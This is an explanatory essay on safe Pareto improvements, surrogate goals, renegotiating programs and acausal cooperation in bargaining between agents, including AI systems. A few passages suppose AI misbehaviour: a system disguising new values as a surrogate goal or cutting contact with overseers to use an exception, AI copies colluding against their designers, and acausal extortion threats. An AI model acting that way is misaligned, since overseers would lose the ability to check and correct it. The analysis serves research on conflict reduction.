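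Unfortunately, neither side wants to hold back once a clash costs so little. If the other side presses one time in 15, pressing is now worth 58 and yielding only 49.3. Both sides therefore need a reason to go on bargaining as if a clash still cost them 100. Research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) looks for ways to give them one. An SPI must leave no agent worse off, whatever the agents' original strategies were. (A Pareto improvement, in economics, makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

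### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. These are the payoffs in the long version of the paper, with Aliceland choosing the row. (The shorter conference version puts war at −5 each.)

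| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, and the game reduces to the four cells at the top left, which form a version of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each demands the desert one time in four, so they go to war one time in 16.

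The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and don't know what the commissions will do. If the parliaments agreed on a forecast, they could sign a deal that gave each country a little more than it was forecast to get. But each may expect its own side to win. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Chicken, where two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss to decide who swerves. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because each gains by claiming to be sure of winning.

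Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution doesn't require a forecast. The parliaments tell both commissions to leave the army at home, and to treat conflicting demands made without armies as if they were as bad as war. The parliaments could do this with contracts that pay the commissions according to the middle column below.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs the commissions bargain over | Payoffs the countries receive |
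|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make demands just as often. Whenever they would have caused a war, they now cause an unarmed dispute that is worth 1 to each country. In the randomising equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

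To define an SPI formally, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the players tell their representatives to play instead. Π(Γ) is the outcome when the representatives play Γ, and **u** gives the players' own payoffs. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of doing better.

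The argument for the Demand Game relies on two assumptions about the representatives:

1. They never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't affect how they play.
2. Once those actions are gone, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

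Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions weak, but acknowledge that both have limits. The first becomes doubtful if the representatives can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. If one commission could bind itself before the other, the two would be back in a commitment race. The second conflicts with Schelling's observation that people often use the names and context of their options to coordinate. A patriotic commissioner who knows that no soldiers will die might demand the desert more often, whatever the contract pays. The method therefore needs representatives whose motives the players can set, which may be more feasible with software than with people.

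Neither country can safely disarm alone, so each instruction applies only if the other country has given a matching one. Otherwise the commission demands the desert with an army. This arrangement is a program game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any SPI in equilibrium, provided that the original game gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Under the two assumptions, deciding whether a game has an SPI belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. A fast method does exist if the players can also create new actions that lead to any mixture of the original outcomes.

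Some SPIs need a commitment from only one side. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so the second guards the resource, which slows both robots down. If the first player commits its robot not to steal, the guarding becomes unnecessary. But this commitment also changes what the first player gains from each project, and the second player may worry that the robots will now settle on the wrong one. The first player therefore also changes its robot's goals to keep the choice between the projects the same.

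### Surrogate goals

A single agent can likewise adopt a surrogate goal, an idea Baumann introduced. The agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something unimportant than about the agent's real goal, so that a threatener prefers to threaten the unimportant thing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda treats surrogate goals as one of the main examples of an SPI.

Suppose Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to. An AI system acting for Bob gives in to this threat 60% of the time, and Alice carries out the threat the other 40%. Alice expects to gain 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = $400, and Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = $4,600.

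Bob now makes the system dislike Alice burning 490 dollars of her own money slightly more than it dislikes losing the 10,000. Alice can threaten to burn the money unless the system pays her. If the system also gives in to this threat 60% of the time, she expects to gain 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 490 = 404 dollars, so she switches to the new threat. When the system refuses, she burns 490 dollars and Bob loses nothing he cares about, so his expected loss falls to 600 dollars.

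The system has to give in to the new threat as often as it did to the original one. If it gave in only 55% of the time, Alice would expect about 330 dollars and would go back to threatening Bob's savings, as she would at any rate below about 59.7%. If it gave in 70% of the time, she would switch to the new threat, but extortion would pay better than before and might attract people who would otherwise have left Bob alone. The new threat must also cost her nearly as much to carry out as the original. If she only had to burn 100 dollars, she could profit from targets that give in just over one time in 11, whereas the original threat pays only against targets that give in more than one time in three.

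The Center calls a target "concession-equivalent" if it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its real goal. The target could follow this policy without changing its values. The small discount, $490 instead of $500, compensates the threatener for the risk that the target isn't committed to the policy. Bob could hardly adopt the policy himself, because Alice would expect him not to care if she burned her money. He needs a successor that does care, or a commitment that Alice can check.

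Surrogate goals make extortion less destructive but do not stop it. When Alice threatened 100 people, 40 paid and the other 60 lost all their savings. If all 100 had surrogate goals, she would still collect 40,000 dollars and would burn 29,400 of it, but nobody would lose their savings. Her profit would rise from 10,000 dollars to 10,600. This outcome is better if the main aim is to prevent threats from being carried out, but not if it is to make extortionists fail.

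### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

Where two sides make incompatible demands, each can submit a program that renegotiates. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define an SPI as a function **f** that replaces each player's program and satisfies **U**(**f**(**p**)) ≥ **U**(**p**) for every possible combination **p** of original programs, with at least one player doing better in at least one case. In the simplest version, each new program contains the old one as its default and works as follows:

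1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it plays its default.

The Center gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over what values to build into a more powerful successor. System A intends to demand a 50% share. System B intends to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If they submit programs that do only this, B sets off the device. If both programs can also renegotiate, they make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both propose that each side try to take over by force without the device. Both sides prefer this conflict to the use of the device. If either program didn't renegotiate, B would still use it.

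As a milder fallback, the parties could agree to honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a lottery over territory, much like the one Clifton adapted from Powell. For Fearon's two states dividing 100 dollars, war is worth 30 dollars to each, while such a lottery is worth 50 if the loser is bound to accept the result. The Center mentions two historical precedents, though with important differences: single combat and "counting coup", in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

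### Playing for tokens

Representatives in the Demand Game have to treat a harmless outcome as if it were a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this requirement with "token games". Each player privately writes down a move, and then both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but they determine how the players have committed to act in the real game.

One example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better for them. But the option is useful to both players, because their combined payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome.

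| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Neither dares** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5. Since this only changes the scale, the players should choose as they would have in the original game, for the sake of their own real payoffs. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays it 3 of the 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they randomise between a real crash and both swerving, in proportions that average −2 each. They then crash five times in 12, instead of every time as in the original game. Two players who could also bind themselves to destroy money could instead swerve and destroy 5 each, which gives the same −2 without a crash.

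Rescaling doesn't work in the 60/40 demand game. Three of its four outcomes already use all 100 units, so any improvement has to leave those three unchanged. Any rescaling that leaves them unchanged also leaves the crash unchanged. Payments between the players don't help either, since there is no surplus to share.

For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell an outsider, in advance, a financial contract whose value depends on how the token game ends. They prove that this allows an SPI in essentially any game where the players' total payoff can vary. In the demand game, an investor could buy the right to collect 150 from each player if both write "press", in which case the players divide the real stakes evenly. Each still loses 100 overall, as in a real clash, but without any fighting. If the investor expects a clash one time in 225, the contract is worth about 1.33,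 or 0.67 per player. Each player's average payoff rises from 49.3 to 50, the most two equally placed players can get. However, the investor profits from a clash and might try to provoke one.

In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that these additions, especially payments between players, made SPIs available much more often and made them larger than earlier methods did. Like the share of games open to extortion by reward, this result comes from random payoffs, so it doesn't show how often real disputes would allow SPIs. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* applies similar reasoning to a third party, such as a friend of both players, who must choose which of two games they will play.

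### Why SPIs might be less likely to backfire

Earlier proposals for reducing conflict tend to change what agents demand. A promise to withdraw encourages both sides to press more often, which causes more clashes. If an AI system is built to be more accommodating, others can exploit it by demanding more. The Center argues that surrogate goals and simulated conflict avoid both problems because each party makes the same demands as it would have under its original strategy.

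SPIs also don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. In the dispute over 100 fields, A and B could each keep their own standard of fairness. They would only have to agree that if their claims clash, they will do something less harmful than fighting, such as leaving the 17 disputed fields idle. The Center adds that an AI system with bad values has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, because it would benefit from them too.

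An SPI has these advantages only "all else equal", that is, compared with the same agents using the same strategies without it. But agents who expect to use an SPI may choose different strategies than they otherwise would.

### Higher demands because failure is cheaper

An agent that expects an SPI to make failed bargaining less harmful may bargain harder, just as it would with a promise to withdraw. In the demand game, suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other side will press. If a clash gives each side -100, pressing has an expected payoff of 44 and yielding 49, so the agent yields. If an SPI ensures that each side gets 30 from a clash instead, the expected payoff of pressing rises to 57, so the agent presses.

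The other side may then stay out, as Clippy did in DiGiovanni's example. If the agent presses only against those who have joined the SPI, another side that intends to yield gets 40 by joining and 50 by staying out. The Center therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent demands the same whether or not the other side has joined, so joining can't weaken the other side's bargaining position.

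A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not participate. In the Center's example, an agent meets the first condition but not the second, because it demands 60% whether or not the counterpart participates but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not.

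The demand game shows how this could happen. If the agent is 90% confident that the other side will join the SPI, its expected payoff from pressing is 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 44 = 55.7, so it commits to pressing against everyone and meets the first condition. A counterpart that has joined and presses gets 30 from the clash instead of losing 100, so joining leaves it better off. But if the counterpart has not joined and presses, both lose 100. Without the prospect of an SPI, the agent would have yielded, avoiding the clash. Even a counterpart that joins and yields does worse, getting 40 instead of the 50 it would have got if nobody had thought of SPIs.

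Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. The Center thinks the argument for participation independence is simple, but the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear. However, the example gives anyone outside the deal a good reason to want foreknowledge independence, because agents that meet this condition are no more likely to fight those without an SPI.

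It is also much harder to meet. Oesterheld gives the example of putting an AI system in charge of his resources in 20 years. It would be a problem, he observes, if knowing that he would be using surrogate goals changed many of his decisions in the meantime. Vojtěch Kovařík, who has also studied simulation in games, objects mainly that SPIs rest on an unrealistic framing, a criticism the Center cites in connection with foreknowledge independence. In the story about the desert, the parliaments change the instructions and the commissions go on bargaining as they always have. But real developers may know about SPIs while they are still deciding how their systems should bargain, and the systems themselves may learn from encounters in which failure did little harm. The assumption that people play similar games alike doesn't deal with this, because it doesn't cover how the players came to play as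 they do.

Surrogate goals might meet the stricter condition if the agent adopts them early enough. A system that truly minds Alice burning 490 dollars will be as careful about provoking her as it would have been with Bob's savings at risk. But if Bob sets the system's demands before giving it the surrogate goal, knowing that his savings will be safe, he has reason to demand more. Oesterheld therefore says that an agent should adopt the surrogate goal before deciding on its other commitments.

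### Rival improvements

Two sides may also want different SPIs. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners, who meet only if both assistants name the same time.

| What the assistants name | First owner gets | Second owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both name slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both name slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both name slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
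| **They name different slots** | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, each insists on its owner's favourite slot and the owners don't meet. Renegotiation would help, but the first assistant might propose slot 1 as the improvement and the second might propose slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem, and it repeats the original bargaining problem.

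DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The first assistant can accept slot 1 and anything that is no better for either side than slot 1, so the second owner never gets more than 1. The second assistant does the same with slot 2. Slot 3 is in both sets, so the owners meet then and get 1 each rather than nothing. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would have given them an average of 2 each.

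Their main theorem generalises this. A player's "Pareto meet minimum" is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling game and 40 in the demand game. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player whose program might leave someone below this level never expects to do worse by adding suitable fallback outcomes to its set. If all the players add them, each gets at least its minimum. The players don't have to agree about how the others will behave, or even have accurate beliefs. In the demand game, two agents that both press would then get at least 40 each, provided that some possible outcome gives them 40 each.

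The theorem guarantees each player only what they would get from the efficient deal that is worst for them. If one player can demand everything, the other's minimum may be zero. That is still far better than a devastating war, so the theorem is more useful to people worried about catastrophe than to people worried about getting a fair share. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee holds in general, because in some cases players with certain beliefs get no more than the minimum.

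The proof requires players to choose their programs independently and to read each other's code exactly. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or respond to the added fallbacks in a way that leaves them worse off. For instance, a program that won't renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program exactly like that program's default. The Center defends this requirement by arguing that an agent can withhold the fallback from counterparts that bargain harder against users of SPIs. A counterpart that bargained harder would then lose the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder.

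One objection is that real agents may not examine their counterparts so closely. An agent that does risks adapting to its counterpart and losing bargaining power, as in a commitment race. To avoid this, an agent may prefer to rely on a crude sign, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does.

The Center has also acknowledged a flaw in Algorithm 2, the paper's procedure for announcing sets. With the added fallbacks, the program offers the minimum to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively it renegotiates. In the demand game, a counterpart that would have included an even split in its set could drop that split and hold out for 60, because it would still get 40 if the attempt failed. Making the offer depend on how the counterpart behaves seems to be the remedy, but the Center still needs to confirm formally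 that this works. Until then, the theorem depends on the counterpart not exploiting the flaw.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues discuss this special class of renegotiation programs. Like Clifton, they note that transparency can make aggressive commitments more attractive, but add that it also makes SPIs possible. Their solution roughly resembles Yudkowsky's rule for disagreements about fairness. An agent accepts only fallbacks that give the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely, so the other side gains nothing by aiming for the fallback instead of conceding. Holding out still becomes less risky, so the offer needs conditions.

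### Better than which alternative

Oesterheld has pointed out a further gap in the case for SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better for everyone than some default doesn't show that anyone should choose it, because a third option may be better still. Aliceland's parliament knows that the new instructions are better than letting the commissions play the original game. But it might do better still by visibly ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army, in the hope that Bobbesia will refrain.

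One response, which DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt, is to look for changes that improve on every possible strategy, including aggressive ones, so that no default has a special status. If Aliceland wants to demand the desert no matter what, it can put that demand in the default part of a renegotiating program, and the program will change the result only when the two sides' demands conflict. Oesterheld's other suggestion is to separate the decisions by adopting the surrogate goal first and then making whatever other choices seem best.

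Neither response solves the problem of proof that Friendly faced with Clippy. The counterpart still has to know what the agent would have demanded if the counterpart had stayed out. It can work this out if both sides can read the programs involved, but most real agents are less transparent. A counterpart that can't verify what the agent would have demanded may reasonably suspect that the offer of an SPI hides a tougher demand.

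The Center wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If a developer gives an AI system a surrogate goal and hands over all the bargaining to it, others would only have to check that the system has the goal. This might be easier than checking what the system would have done in other circumstances, though nobody has shown that it is. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld take a different approach and look for SPIs that use commitments others can verify afterwards.

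The theory also needs to cover agents that commit at different times. An agent that moves first can influence the other's choice by announcing its own, and the existing proofs assume this doesn't happen. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument still holds in this case, but researchers there haven't yet checked this carefully.

### How early rules could rule SPIs out

The Center expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help, since all parties gain from them. But it worries that people or early AI systems could remove the opportunity by mistake, for example by binding a system to a crude bargaining position that leaves no room for a fallback, or by damaging the other side's reasons for joining. If surrogate goals work only when they are adopted before other commitments, a developer who first decides how a system will respond to threats may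 be too late to add one.

Sensible precautions against other dangers could have the same effect. The Center imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from human wishes. If a war between AI systems then kills everyone, nobody can give that approval, so the surviving system can't adopt a surrogate goal, even if one would protect what it values from the worst threats.

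To solve this, the Center proposes an exception that permits the change if it is a surrogate goal and the system can't reach any humans. The Center thinks this would add very little risk. That may be right for a system that applies the exception honestly, but a system that wanted different values could describe them as a surrogate goal, or cut off contact with its overseers and then claim that it couldn't reach them. Developers would have to be able to check both conditions at a time when the system supposedly can't reach them.

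The Center hopes to collect more such cases and turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. It also recognises that warnings against ruling out SPIs could backfire, for instance by making systems so reluctant to bind themselves that they delay the commitments an SPI depends on.

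## Reasoning about agents one cannot communicate with

Agents in a program game, or agents agreeing on a safe Pareto improvement, must be able to check something about each other, such as a program or a contract. Agents that follow evidential or logical decision theory might cooperate without any contact if they have good reason to believe they think alike.

The clearest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it in another room. A CDT agent defects because it can't affect the copy's choice. The copy does the same, so both get 1. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will too. An LDT agent cooperates because it and its copy run the same procedure. In either case, both get 3.

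Most agents that meet are not copies. Suppose that whatever the agent chooses, the other player makes the same choice with probability *r*. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

- Cooperating: 3 × *r* + 0 × (1 − *r*) = 3*r*
- Defecting: 1 × *r* + 5 × (1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*

If *r* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, cooperating is better when 3*r* is greater than 5 − 4*r*, or when *r* is above 5/7 (about 71%). At 80%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) would calculate this way. An agent using logical decision theory (LDT) counts a match only if both players are running the same procedure, and nobody has worked out precisely when two similar procedures count as the same.

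### Superrationality

In *Scientific American* in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality". He argued that if such a problem has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so each should expect the others to choose as they do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter tried on his friends. Each of 20 players cooperates or defects without talking to the others. Cooperating gives every other player $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

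Of Hofstadter's 20 friends, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. Scott Buresh came close to Hofstadter's argument but defected. He assumed everyone was thinking as he was, and since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he guessed a third of the players would. He then worked out that defecting would pay him three times as much as cooperating. He was furious with the others when he heard that most of them had defected too.

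Cooperation requires less similarity between players in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs a player 5 dollars and earns them 2 dollars for each additional cooperator, so it pays if it is evidence of more than 2.5 additional cooperators among the other 19 players. Each of the others must therefore be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if the player cooperates than if the player defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same difference is 43 points at the 5/7 threshold.

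Information about the other players can destroy this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict everyone's reply and tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives no further evidence about what the others will do, so the player defects to gain 5 dollars. When everyone hears such a forecast, nearly everyone defects. A reliable forecast that everyone would cooperate would also give each player a reason to defect. A single player might benefit from hearing the forecast, but everyone does worse when all the players hear it. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". The players could protect themselves by committing beforehand to ignore the forecast, and an updateless agent would ignore it even without such a commitment.

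The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found in experiments that 97% of people defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. The usual explanation is that they are reasoning badly, but Oesterheld points out that this pattern is also expected if people treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. He thinks most people have no strong intuitions in daily life that their choices are evidence of this sort.

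### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much on Earth, where agents are relatively few and can usually cooperate by ordinary means, such as returning favours. His proposal concerns a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain vast numbers of agents that people can never contact.

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and science. Elsewhere, an agent that values art lives among plenty of art and much suffering, which it could easily reduce. If the two agents reason alike, each one's decision to promote the other's values is evidence that the other is doing the same. Both can then expect to gain far more than they give up.

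The partners don't have to check on each other. In an *Invitation to comment on a draft* of the paper, Oesterheld compares this to playing against a copy of oneself, where knowing in advance that the copy reasons similarly is enough. An agent may also help someone who can never return the favour, because doing so is evidence that others in a similar position will help the agent.

Even a very weak correlation with each distant agent can matter if there are many of them. If an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. One objection is that some agents might be negatively correlated, so that cooperating would be evidence that they defect. Oesterheld replies that learning of one cooperator should normally raise one's estimate of how many others cooperate, and that evolution is unlikely to produce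 many agents that reverse the usual reasoning.

Deciding what cooperation requires is harder when the agents' situations differ. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players who can't communicate own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
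|---|---|---|---|
| **What each owns** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| **One possible exchange** | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |
| **Another possible exchange** | 2 vanilla | 1½ strawberry | ½ strawberry, 2 vanilla |

If a cake of a player's less favoured flavour is worth 1, the players start with 3, 3 and 1. The first exchange would give them 5, 4 and 2, and the second would instead give them 4, 6 and 2.5. Everyone gains from either exchange, but the first player prefers the first and the other two prefer the second. So even though the players reason alike, they still face a bargaining problem, which they have to solve without talking. Oesterheld suggests that all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. They would still have to choose the same weights independently, and there is no obvious common scale for comparing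 one agent's gains with another's.

Oesterheld hopes that future AI systems will be better at working out what distant agents value, and recommends making sure they reason well about decision theory. The proposal still depends on the universe being large enough and on CDT being wrong, or at least incomplete. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research lists work up to 2025 but says the subject is not currently one of the Center's priorities.

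### Threats from imagined agents

If an agent adjusts its behaviour to what it believes distant agents are doing, one of them might try to exploit this. In principle, a distant agent could commit to causing harm unless agents elsewhere do what it wants, and those agents might comply if they work out that such a commitment probably exists. Writers on decision theory call this "acausal extortion", because the threatener has no causal influence on its target. In the best-known version, a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk, a future AI system punishes people who foresaw it but didn't help create it.

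The idea of acausal extortion has frightened some people, but there are good reasons to think it doesn't work against humans. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, relies mainly on an explanation Yudkowsky gave in 2014. Once such an AI system existed, it couldn't change the past, so punishing people would use resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that this argument alone is not conclusive, because a decision theory that allows cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma might also give a threatener a reason to carry out its threat.

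However, that kind of cooperation requires each side to know a great deal about how the other decides. The AI system would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to act on it. It would have a reason to follow through only if its targets could foresee whether it would. Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to be open to such blackmail, even if they tried to be. The essay adds that making a specific deal with a future AI system would require simulating it in great detail, and that vaguely imagining one is not enough.

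A reader asked why the AI system wouldn't carry out the threat if doing so made people even slightly more likely to comply. People who can't tell whether a system would punish them will respond the same way whether or not it would, so punishing them adds no pressure to comply.

Andrew Critch gives a broader reason to worry less. He expects that distant agents able to deal with each other at all would form something like a society with shared norms, and could refuse to deal with those who break them. This is speculative, and his essay describes the topic as unsettled.

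Dwelling on such threats also does no good. If they don't work, there is nothing to worry about, and if they somehow did, thinking about them in detail could only make a person more vulnerable to them. According to the essay, about once a month LessWrong's moderators see a new user who is anxious about the subject, and further explanation rarely reassures these users. The essay recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and other things to think about, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts persist.

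Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish even his refutation, because explaining why a threat fails might help somebody repair it. He thinks experts generally should not discuss dangerous ideas in public, even to explain why the ideas don't work. The risk here seems small, since he knew of nobody the supposed threat had worked on, but the benefit was also limited if explanations seldom calm people who are already frightened.

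These reassurances apply to people. One commenter agreed that such extortion probably fails between humans and AI systems, but worried that once advanced AI existed, two AI systems might know enough about each other for a threat to have some effect.

### Simulating another agent for too long

Wei Dai worries that an AI system reasoning about these questions by itself could make subtle mistakes. For instance, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent an incentive to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour.

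The demand game shows how this could happen. If A simulates B and adapts, B gets 60 by pressing and 40 by yielding, just as when A reads B's demand. Suppose that when A doesn't simulate B, it presses one time in five. B then gets an average of 28 by pressing and 48 by yielding. Pressing therefore gets B 20 more than yielding if A simulates it, and 20 less if A doesn't, so B commits to pressing if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to simulate it. A then gets only 40 if it simulates B, and if it doesn't, there is a one in five chance that both lose 100.

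The danger arises only if B can predict how A thinks. A could protect itself by stopping the simulation before it reaches B's decision. In a 2018 discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that a first powerful AI system might be safe using CDT if, among other restrictions, it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability. Such a system would miss any gains from cooperating with distant agents, but it would also have less reason to simulate them.

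### When a choice reveals nothing new

Both the hope of cooperating with distant agents and the fear of extortion depend on the idea that an agent's own choice gives it new evidence about others. Sceptics doubt that this is often true.

In Yudkowsky's variant of the smoking example, a gene makes people chew gum and leaves them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Because most chewers have the gene, chewers die more often overall, so EDT might seem to advise against gum.

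But the gene presumably works by making people want gum. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence that they carry the gene, and acting on the desire gives them no more. If the desire makes it 90% likely that they have the gene, their chance of dying is about 81% if they chew and 90% if they don't, so EDT recommends chewing. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", after the urge, or tickle, that the person notices.

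Apparent correlations between people can disappear in the same way. Suppose two people each cooperate 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons. They make the same choice 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But if one of them knows the other's habits, she learns nothing more about the other's choice from her own. The other will cooperate 90% of the time whatever she does, so she can expect 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. The 5/7 rule applies only when the other player would be equally likely to match cooperation and defection.

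In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni uses the tickle defence against the claim that everyday life is full of situations like Newcomb's problem. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, gave the example of a job candidate whose demeanour affects both how boldly they act and what the interviewer thinks. DiGiovanni replies that resolving to be bold helps in the ordinary causal way, by changing the candidate's demeanour. A candidate who has already made a shy impression can't undo it by choosing to act boldly.

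Oesterheld thinks superrationality survives this objection. The gene causes both the desire and the disease, whereas similar agents make the same choice because they reason the same way. His argument also needs only a tiny correlation with each distant agent, because there is an enormous number of them. There are far fewer agents on Earth, so if the tickle defence removes most of the correlation, both the benefits and the dangers of superrationality here are probably small. Copies of an AI system could be an exception, and they might cooperate with each other against their designers' wishes.

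### Slowing the race between AI developers

*How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race* applies these ideas to a more practical problem, in which two companies are each racing to build a superintelligent AI system that serves its own values. If they hurry, they are more likely to build one that serves nobody's values and kills everyone. The essay proposes that both slow down, and that the winner tell its AI system to serve a mixture of both companies' values. The loser's share would depend on how likely it had been to win and on how likely it was to have followed the same procedure. A superintelligent system could tell whether the loser would have shared, so each company has a reason to be one that would share if it won.

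DiGiovanni replied with a simple model, using made-up numbers. If both companies speed up, everyone dies. If only one does, it has an 80% chance of winning. If the winner keeps everything, each company's expected share of the future is:

| | Other slows down | Other speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Speed up** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is another version of Chicken. Each company may speed up because it expects the other to settle for a 20% chance, which is better than extinction. If both speed up, they get nothing. A promise to share equally if both slow down doesn't remove this temptation, because a company gets 0.8 by speeding up alone and only 0.5 by sharing.

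DiGiovanni also objects that the sharing would happen only after the race. A company can say it intends to share, but once it has won, it has no incentive to do so, and different people may be in charge by then. The superintelligent system that could check the loser's intentions doesn't exist while the companies are deciding whether to slow down, so neither can verify what the other would do if it won. A winner that followed LDT might still keep its word if the loser had been able to predict its decision accurately, but rival executives can hardly predict each other that well. A commenter on the essay doubted that the way AI companies make decisions encourages this kind of reasoning.

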